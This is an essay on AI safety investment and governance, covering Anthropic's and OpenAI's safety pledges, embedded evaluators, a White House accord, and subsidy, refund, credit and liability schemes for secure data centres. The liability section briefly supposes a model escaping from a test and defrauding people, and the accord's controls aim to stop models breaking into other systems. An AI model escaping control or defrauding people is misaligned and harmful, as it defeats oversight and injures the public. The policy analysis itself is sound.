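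Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. This would be an improvement for safety infrastructure, because an accountant can check whether a company spent the money. Some of the existing goals are much easier to meet. In February Anthropic set a goal of launching "moonshot" research into security, and by 2 April it reported that it had launched the projects. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

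Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he treats the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments and as a matter of trust. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

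The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do. But it also means the developer with the best-known promise to put safeguards first would not unilaterally promise SL4, let alone SL5. Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, although Anthropic once delayed training by more than a month to protect its weights.

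### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learning how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, over the next four years. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to the promised 20%.

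OpenAI's Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August 2024 he said that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differs from a promise about long-term alignment research, because a company-wide total could include filters and pre-release tests that OpenAI needs to sell its products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it kept either promise.

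The original wording also did not make clear whether the researchers should have a fifth of the chips throughout the four years or only by the end. And because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, it would amount to a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity rose tenfold, the full 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

A developer can easily take back computing power it has committed to safety, since a manager can give the chips to a product team the next day. A shielded building is harder to reassign, so once a developer has paid for one, outsiders can be more confident that the protection will last. But developers are reluctant to promise such a building because they can't easily recover its cost.

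### How a conditional promise could help

A choice between two companies, each deciding whether to build a secure site, illustrates Anthropic's collective action problem. If both build, each gains 50, mainly because a disaster becomes less likely. If only one builds, it loses 40, while the other gains 60 by getting some of the safety without paying for it. If neither builds, both get 0.

| One company's choice | Its result if the other builds | Its result if the other does not |
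|---|---|---|
| Build | 50 | –40 |
| Do not build | 60 | 0 |

Each company does better by not building, whatever the other does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the other builds, and 0 instead of losing 40 if the other doesn't. So neither builds, although both would prefer that both build. The companies know all these numbers, so the only obstacle is the lack of private reward, not uncertainty.

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to act if named others do the same or a stated event occurs. Suppose one company promises to build if and only if the other builds, and the second company can verify that the promise is binding. The second company can no longer get 60 by refusing to build, because the first would refuse too. It now gets 50 if it builds and 0 if it doesn't, so it builds.

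Since secure sites take years to complete, the companies would have to check each other's progress. They could divide the work into ten stages and start each one only after both had finished the one before. If losses rise in proportion to spending, a company whose partner dropped out during the first stage would lose about 4 instead of 40.

### What breaks the arrangement

A company that only pretends to build gets 60 if it succeeds and 0 if the other company finds out in time to stop its own work. Cheating is then worthwhile only when the chance of being found out is below one in six. A fairly small chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating, but the discovery must come before the honest company has spent its money. Outsiders can see a building go up, but they can't easily tell whether the shielding works or whether an employee has connected the secure network to an ordinary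 one.

Companies outside the arrangement pose a different problem. If a third developer builds nothing and takes business worth 30 from each of the other two, they still gain 20 each by building. If it takes 60, they would each lose 10 by building, so they will not build. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one in the table, largely for this reason. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever the leaders promised. His objection is stronger against pauses than against shielding, because a developer can keep training models at its old site while it pays for shielding at a new one, which would give its rivals a smaller opening.

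Costs may also differ. Suppose one company would have to rebuild an old site, at an extra cost of 60. It would lose 10 if both companies built, so it would prefer that neither did, and a promise from the other company to build would not change that. The company with the cheaper site could pay it 20, which would leave the payer with a gain of 30 and the other with a gain of 10. But payments between competitors would attract legal scrutiny.

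American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agreed to hold back new models until everyone's site was secure, they would be limiting what customers could buy. A shared technical standard would be easier to defend, but even that could create legal risk if it discouraged companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A developer that published its own conditional promise, without negotiating it with rivals, would probably run less risk.

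### The conditions in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic has already made some promises of this type. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic has promised that if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

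If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does. This commitment no longer binds Anthropic if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument.

Anthropic promises that if a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay anything. If Google built an SL4 data centre, Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power, could argue that the same protection would cost it more than it had cost Google, and so the promise would not apply.

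Both promises to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable". Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress in the field. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A developer that waited until a model qualified to order a secure building would not have the building for years, so the promises are better suited to stopping work than to starting construction.

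If two developers both promised only to match the other, each could wait indefinitely for the other to go first without breaking its word. A company that trusted the other's promise could safely go first, but Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions have been met. Its policy still reserves the right to pause in other circumstances.

### The pledges of September 2026

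On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work at a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If developers kept these pledges, they would help create the outside evaluation capacity that no single company has had much reason to build.

Anthropic has done the most so far. Its first choice of assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, was controversial because the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against using assessors that do other significant business with the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. At that minimum, Anthropic would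 spend an average of $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the computing payments it owes over the next 12 months.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the request.

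METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers see less but can still publish freely, while those at the bottom, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a developer they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards the full promise.

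President Trump and executives of six companies had signed the accord on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's own title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the signatories from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems
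- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the process and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It does not specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. The participating companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

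The accord's signers met administration officials on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make the promises easier to check, but it is too early to say whether the companies will keep them.

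These pledges consist almost entirely of staff, software and access, so little of the cost is sunk. None of the accord's four layers calls for shielded buildings or a particular level of protection against theft. The pledges could still make a later promise about buildings more believable. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies gave it enough access, METR or a security specialist in the same position could tell each company whether the other had built what it claimed, without revealing the design. That would make cheating in the two-company example much harder.

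The accord does less to reduce regulatory uncertainty. A company that follows it gets no protection from another export control directive and no assurance that a future regulator will accept its auditor. The company may get a clue about future law, since, according to the document, its measures could later become legal requirements. Karnofsky has likewise found from experience that policymakers are much more willing to require things that developers already do.

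### Making a promise costly to break

A developer that wanted others to rely on its promise could arrange to lose something by breaking it.

| Method | What the company would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money held by a trustee | Somebody must judge whether the company kept its word |
| Contract | Damages, or payments it cannot cancel | The other party may agree to change the terms |
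| Board duty | Directors' approval and their reputations | The company can often rewrite the duty |
| Law on published plans | A fine | Companies can publish modest plans |

A deposit can work even if it is smaller than the cost of building. In the two-company example, a company that expects the other to build gains only 10 by breaking its promise. It would keep the promise if breaking it meant losing a deposit of more than 10, or more than 20 if there were only an even chance that anyone would notice. The trustee would have to return the money if the other company backed out, since otherwise neither would risk signing. No frontier developer appears to have made a deposit of this kind, though those with large cash reserves could easily afford one.

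Anthropic has contracts that commit it to pay for computing power. Similar contracts could cover a secure site, if a data centre operator agreed to build in shielding. A defence agency could also require SL4 by a certain date and claim damages for delay. Contracts work best when the other party cares about the protection, because a landlord that only wanted its rent might let the developer cancel the shielding for a fee.

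Board duties are cheaper but weaker. Under Anthropic's policy, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models matter less to the total danger because of its rivals' models. The trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trust could not stop it from weakening a promise. The accord's board committees may have even less power, because the accord lets each company set up its own.

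Any method that binds a developer before the rules are finished also takes away its option to wait. If a regulator later requires a different design, the company may have to choose between losing its deposit and building the wrong thing. Karnofsky similarly argues that fixed promises in safety policies generally can tie a company to measures that turn out to be poor uses of its effort. A better contract might specify which attackers a site must stop instead of the materials in its walls, and return the deposit if the law required something incompatible.

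California's fine for departing from a published safety plan is at most $1 million per violation, so a company that saved $2 billion by cancelling an SL5 site could pay it 2,000 times before losing money. A larger fine would make a plan harder to ignore, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. Lawmakers could prevent companies from writing modest plans by setting a minimum level of protection, but that protection would then be a legal requirement, no longer a voluntary commitment.

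## What can governments do to bring the investment forward?

Governments could subsidise safety infrastructure to make up for the lack of private reward, since it mainly protects people other than the developer. They could also protect developers from regulatory uncertainty by promising compensation if later rules require a different design from the one already built. Governments could do both, but so far they have mostly paid for research, and none appears to have promised a developer anything for building a secure site early.

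The kind of help a company needs depends on why it isn't investing. In the earlier example, the facility cost 100 and prevented 140 of harm to other people, but it was worth only 40 to a company that knew no regulator would ever recognise it. That company needs a payment of 60, and assurances about future rules won't persuade it to invest. A company that sees an even chance of recognition only needs a guarantee that it will be compensated if recognition never comes, which costs the public half as much on average.

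### Who should pay for a shared benefit?

Economists call clean air a *public good* because one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can shut anyone out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but shares the benefits with everyone, so companies and countries are tempted to let others pay. An SL5 data centre is only partly a public good. Its owner can keep rivals off the computers, but those rivals still benefit if no hostile state steals the model.

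If the 140 of harm fell equally on ten countries, each would save 14 by preventing it, so none would pay the 60 alone, although together they would be 80 better off. If 90 of the harm fell on one country, it would gain 30 by paying the full 60, even if the others paid nothing. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few powerful states may be in this position. The United States may well be one of them, at least when rival states steal from American developers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

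This does not settle whether taxpayers should pay, because a law that made the company build the facility would prevent the same 140 of harm. Blomquist and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and they warn that treating safety as a collective responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable. They also note that some safety work makes models more capable, so a public fund could end up paying for a better product.

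### Permits, research money and contracts

In early 2025, IFP proposed that the US government reward developers mainly by helping them build faster. It would set up Special Compute Zones, where companies could build groups of data centres using at least 5 gigawatts of power, as much as several nuclear plants produce. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power stations. In return, the companies would have to protect their systems against the most sophisticated attackers.

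Delays are expensive for a developer because its chips lose value quickly. IFP estimates that a data centre costs about $11,250 a year per advanced chip when the cost is spread over four years, and that electricity adds only about 5%. If a $10 billion data centre lost its value evenly over four years, each idle month would cost about $208 million. A developer whose equipment was waiting for power could afford the extra $2 billion for SL5 if the bargain let it open ten months sooner.

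The US government has attached conditions to federal help before. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, companies had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take money back from those that break the conditions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls the exchange of faster permits for stronger security "a pro-social and eminently achievable goal".

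The exchange works only while the government has something developers need. A company that already has power and permits gains little by accepting security conditions, and a government that grants permits without conditions cannot trade them for security later. IFP would also shorten environmental reviews and might override state and local restrictions, so people living near the sites could bear some of the burden that taxpayers avoid.

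IFP also proposes that the government offer security expertise. Intelligence agencies would help design the sites, attack them to find weaknesses, and screen staff. This may matter as much as the permits, because only the government can grant security clearances. IFP lists seven existing standards as a useful baseline, but concedes that they would not fully protect a site from the best attackers.

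The UK has started with research. Its programme on secure AI infrastructure brings together the science ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The programme may cover eight areas, including moving data safely between secure and ordinary networks and detecting intruders on the fast connections between chips. The government said its January 2026 call for information would shape technical pilots but was not a procurement or funding competition. The call included no budget, and by May the government had listed no summary of the responses on its web page.

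A separate British fund, the Alignment Project, pays for research into making AI systems act as people intend. It had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round was due to open that summer. The fund is a practical answer to free-riding because it gets rival developers to contribute to research they can all use. But it does not build secure sites, and £27 million is only about 2% of the extra $2 billion for one SL5 data centre in the earlier illustration.

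Governments can also use their position as customers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests giving developers with a strong safety record priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. Large technology companies seem to care about this business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that they were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

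A government can go further and promise to buy something before it exists, provided it meets a stated specification. The US government did this during Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. For AI, a government might promise to rent space in any data centre that passed an SL5 test. The facility in the example is worth only 40 without recognition, partly because so few other customers want shielding. If a defence agency promised to pay 60 in rent whenever the regulator did not recognise the facility, the company could recover its full 100 and would lose nothing by building early. If the agency valued the space at 40, the public would bear a net cost of 20 each time the agency had to pay. That would happen half the time, so the average cost would be 10.

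A promise made in advance also protects the developer from an agency that might demand better terms once the site is built. Such a promise suits sites that run finished models better than sites that train new ones, because a defence agency can use a secure copy of a model but has less need for a frontier training site. RAND wants detailed design and prototyping to begin on sites that run finished models.

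### Tax credits and spending that would happen anyway

Arbel also proposes tax credits for AI safety research and for customers who use certified systems. Arbel answers the objection that frontier developers are already among the richest companies in the world by pointing to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged research into rare diseases. Drug companies were also rich then, but the Act's tax credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades.

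The comparison is helpful, but a new drug is easier to identify than new safety work. Arbel accepts this as the most serious objection, since many safety scores improve simply because a model becomes more capable. Arbel would use audits, and doubts that companies would make much effort to divert a modest subsidy to capabilities work. But companies could easily claim the credit for work they already planned to do.

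Suppose a developer spends 100 a year on safety, and a 25% tax credit leads it to spend 120. The government pays 30 for 20 of extra spending. If the credit covered only spending above last year's level, the government would pay 5 for the same increase. But a developer that expected the credit could cut its spending now to lower that level, and a fast-growing developer would collect money for increases it would have made anyway.

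A credit limited to shielding, guarded entrances and isolated networks would waste less money than a broader one, because developers have little commercial reason to buy these things. It would also pay for the parts of a secure site that are hardest to reuse.

| Programme or proposal | What it offers | Status and results |
|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones | Faster permits and loans in return for security | Proposal from IFP |
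| UK work on secure AI infrastructure | Research and possible pilots | Call closed in February 2026; no summary listed by May |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million in grants | 60 projects chosen by February 2026 |
| Safety tax credits and priority for contracts | Lower taxes and easier sales | Proposals from Arbel |

### A grant now or a refund later

Suppose the government wants the company to build now but does not yet know what it will require. Without help, the company gains 10 on average by building now and 40 by waiting. A grant of 30 raises the gain from building now to 40, so any small benefit from having the facility early makes building now the better choice.

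The grant will bring the investment forward only if the company cannot claim it later. Otherwise, the company will wait to see whether the regulator recognises the design. If it does, the company will build at a net cost of 70 and gain 110 after that cost. Recognition happens half the time, so waiting is worth 55 on average, compared with 40 for building now. The government would then spend 15 on average on a facility that the company would have built without a grant.

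The government can promise a refund to companies whose facilities it does not recognise, so it pays nothing to those whose investments succeed. A refund of 60 covers a company's whole loss, so the company gains 80 half the time and breaks even otherwise.

| Offer | Average gain from building now | Average gain from waiting | Average public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Grant of 30, only now | 40 | 40 | 30 |
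| Grant of 30, kept open | 40 | 55 | 15, since the company waits |
| Refund of 60 if not recognised | 40 | 40 | 30 |

The grant and the refund cost the same in this example, but the refund has an advantage when the company thinks rejection is more likely than the government does. Officials may put the chance that they will reject the design at one in five, while the company fears it is one in two. The refund is then worth 30 to the company but costs the government only 12 by its own estimate. A grant large enough to persuade the company would still cost 30.

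Either offer can be smaller if the facility is useful in the meantime. If it would save or earn the company 24 during the wait, as in the earlier example, a refund of 12 is enough and costs the government 6 on average. But only the company knows how useful the facility would be, and it has a strong incentive to understate this. The government could ask developers to bid the smallest refund they would accept, but with about five frontier developers, the bidding might not be very competitive.

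A full refund can also make a company careless, because it loses nothing if the regulator rejects a poor design. The government could refund 50 instead of 60, so the company would lose 10 in the bad case. It could also require the site to pass an agreed test before the company qualified for a refund. The refund would then cover a sound building that the new rules happened not to favour, but not one that failed to keep attackers out. The body that runs the test should not have to pay the refunds from its own budget, since it might then approve a weak site to save money.

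The offer also needs a deadline, because otherwise a government could avoid paying by never deciding. For example, the company could claim the money if the regulator had not recognised the site by 2032.

A later government might still refuse to pay. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that the government will keep its promise, the refund of 60 is worth 30 in the bad case, or 15 on average, and closes only half the gap. Something similar happened to the coal plants when the replacement rule did not accept their saved pollution permits. A contract that a court can enforce is safer than a policy announcement. It is safer still if the government deposits the 60 with a trustee, who returns it to the government if the regulator recognises the facility. A grant paid today avoids the problem, but only partly if a later government can demand the money back.

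For the SL5 data centre in the earlier illustration, with the same odds and recovery rate, the refund would be $1.2 billion and the average cost $600 million. That is a lot of money for one site, but the government would pay the refund only if it failed to recognise the design.

### Credit for early action

A government can also promise *early-action credits*, which let qualifying investments made before a regime begins count towards its requirements. Resolution II did something similar for seabed explorers. In the late 1990s, the US Congress considered such credits for companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions early.

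Those companies had reason to worry that acting early would hurt them. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and one voluntarily cuts its emissions to 80. If a later law orders every factory to cut its current emissions by a fifth, the early mover has to cut to 64, while its rival only has to cut to 80. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) reported that some companies supported early-action programmes because they needed assurance that the government would reward rather than punish their efforts. ICCP, an industry group, wanted Congress to guarantee in law that a future programme would not put early movers at a disadvantage.

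*S. 547*, a 1999 U.S. Senate bill with twelve sponsors from both parties, including Joe Biden, would have let the president sign agreements that gave companies credit for voluntary emissions cuts. Companies could have used the credits in any future domestic programme that required lower emissions, according to a summary from Kansas State University.

The idea was popular, but people disagreed about how to apply it. projectfinance.law's *Congress considers rewards for reducing greenhouse gas emissions* describes disputes over whether companies should get credit for "business as usual" cuts, what starting point to use, and how growing industries could qualify. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic, quoted four basic problems from GAO's *Climate Change* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors: deciding which cuts qualify, who owns them, whether to count them by company or by project,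 and how to check them.

A credit for secure data centres would raise four questions. The first is whether the developer would have made the investment anyway, which seems true of an encrypted chip it already needed but not of shielding. The second is who gets the credit. If Anthropic trains a model in a secure building that Google owns, both may claim it unless the law specifies which company is eligible. The third is whether to credit sites or companies. A developer with one excellent site and four ordinary ones should probably get credit only for the excellent site. The fourth is how to verify the work, since an inspector would have to test the shielding instead of relying on receipts.

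The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Credit for Early Implementation* objected on political grounds, arguing that the credits would give companies a financial reason to lobby for a mandatory programme, because they could use the credits only if one followed. The institute opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, so it saw this lobbying as a danger. Supporters of AI licensing might welcome it, but developers with credits would lobby for a licence that accepted what they had already built.

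Congress never passed the bill, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A company that had cut its emissions only to earn the credits would have received nothing from the federal government. An early-action credit therefore offers little to a developer that fears there will never be a licensing regime.

In the example, suppose the 50% chance that the facility goes unrecognised is made up of a 30% chance that the regulator chooses another design and a 20% chance that no regime arrives. A firm credit removes the first risk, so the early builder gains 52 on average. Waiting is worth 40 if a company that waited could not profitably build the regulator's other design, and 64 if it could. In the second case, the government could close the gap by adding a refund of 60 if no regime arrived. The refund would cost 12 on average, much less than a refund without a credit, but the regulator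 would have to accept early sites that it would not otherwise have chosen.

Bringing the investment forward raises the risk that early sites prove inadequate. Officials could reduce this risk by giving credit for stopping a specified type of attacker, rather than for buying particular equipment, and by letting the credit expire. They also have to consider companies that do not exist yet. If only developers that build before 2028 can get a credit worth 30, a start-up founded in 2029 pays 30 more for the same permission. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against rules that put more cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. A credit helps cautious developers but can also concentrate power, so the start-up should at least be able to qualify by meeting the same test.

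### Provisional licences and protection from later rules

A *provisional licence* would let a developer do something now, on stated terms, until permanent rules arrived. If the licence earned the facility's owner an extra 10 a year for three years, it would be worth 30, enough to make building now as good as waiting. The American seabed mining law of 1980 was meant to be provisional in this way.

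It is hard to find something to license, because an American AI developer, unlike a seabed miner, can already operate without permission. But the developer lacks protection from sudden orders like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable. Under a provisional licence, officials could promise to publish their tests, decide within 30 days and give the holder a hearing before suspending a model. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $1 billion, and the licence cut the yearly chance of one from 20% to 5%. The licence would then be worth $150 million a year, or $450 million over three years. That covers three-quarters of the $600 million average loss from building the SL5 site early.

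But the government would be rewarding developers for reducing one danger by giving up some of its freedom to act against another. A secure building does not make a model refuse dangerous requests, so the licence would need a separate test of the model's behaviour. Officials would also have to keep the power to act in a real emergency.

A developer also needs protection from hold-up once it has built a site. The government could promise not to add requirements for, say, ten years. But if somebody discovered in the third year that spies could read signals through the walls, that promise would leave the public with an insecure site for another seven years.

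A limit on the owner's costs would be safer than a ban on new rules. The regulator could order any upgrade it needed, but the owner would pay only the first 20, and the government the rest. In the example, the owner would then keep at least 60 of its gain of 80 from a recognised site. The limit might cover the walls and basic layout for ten years, but not the software.

### Liability protection in return for private oversight

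Like California's SB 813, Ball's paper proposes rewarding developers with protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. One of these bodies would audit each participating developer every year, and victims could not sue the developer for harm other people caused by misusing its models.

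A developer would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its certifier found that it had broken the standards. Even with the protection, it could be sued over its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people. Ball also suggests a version that would cover only accidents below a certain threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

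Ball argues that developers of general-purpose technology should not be liable for everything people do with it, just as a telephone company is not liable when a customer commits fraud by phone. Leaving the rules to the courts also creates uncertainty, since a judge and jury without expertise in AI might set the first important standard in an unusual case. Protection from liability could therefore reduce uncertainty as well as reward safety.

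If the protection were worth 30 to the company and the certifier required a secure site, the protection would close the gap between building now and waiting, with no public spending. But victims would lose money. Ball notes that they receive about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, so a company that avoided 30 in awards would leave victims about 15 worse off. The bargain would benefit the public only if the certifier's standards prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

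Developers may expect to lose few lawsuits over thefts by foreign states, so the certifier would have to require the secure site in exchange for protection against more ordinary lawsuits. IFP would similarly require it in exchange for faster permits.

Developers might look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would have the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of all its clients, even those that had done nothing wrong. Every developer would then have a reason to choose a strict certifier, but could be less sure of keeping its protection. If a certifier had a one-in-ten chance of losing its licence each year, a client would have about a 35% chance of keeping its protection for ten years. A careful developer would need time to move to another certifier before its protection ended.

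Ball would also keep certifiers independent by making their staff sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. These rules would help prevent large developers from shaping the standards to suit their own sites, but would make it harder to hire people who understand the technology.

### The case for making developers pay

The strongest argument against all these offers is that the companies creating the danger should pay to reduce it. Anthropic's computing contracts show that they can afford to. If the law made every frontier developer build the facility, each facility would prevent 140 of harm and cost its owner at most 60, at no cost to taxpayers.

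A mandate needs a standard, however, and writing one takes time. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, suggest a way to begin with a less detailed one. The government would set the outcome, such as keeping out a certain type of attacker. Developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would work out how to achieve that outcome. Ball drew on a later version of this idea but made joining voluntary. Clark and Hadfield recognise that private overseers can fail, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

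Governments could also charge for risk. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that developers buy permits for the computing power they use in their largest training runs. A developer that independent evaluators judged safer would need fewer permits for the same run. Suppose a run needed 800 permits at a secure site and 1,200 at an ordinary one. At 0.15 each, the secure site would save its owner 60, enough to make it worth building even if it earned nothing else from recognition. The government could spend the permit revenue on audits and other safety work.

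Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the rules. Permit prices can also crash, as they did in the EU's carbon market, which had too many permits at first. If the price of AI permits fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the secure site would save only 20. A developer that had counted on the higher price would face a new kind of regulatory uncertainty.

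A simple levy could start sooner, because officials would not need to know the final design. A 1% charge on the computing payments Anthropic owes over the next 12 months would raise about $700 million, more than a third of the extra cost of one SL5 site. The money could pay for a pilot facility, tests of competing designs or the industry-funded standards body Demis Hassabis has proposed.

Developers could pay for their own refunds through a shared fund. If five developers each put in 30, the expected cost of one developer's refund, the fund would hold 150. But they would probably all use similar designs, so a regulator that rejected one site would reject them all, and the fund would owe 300. Either the developers would have to pay in much more before anyone built, or the government would have to cover the shortfall.
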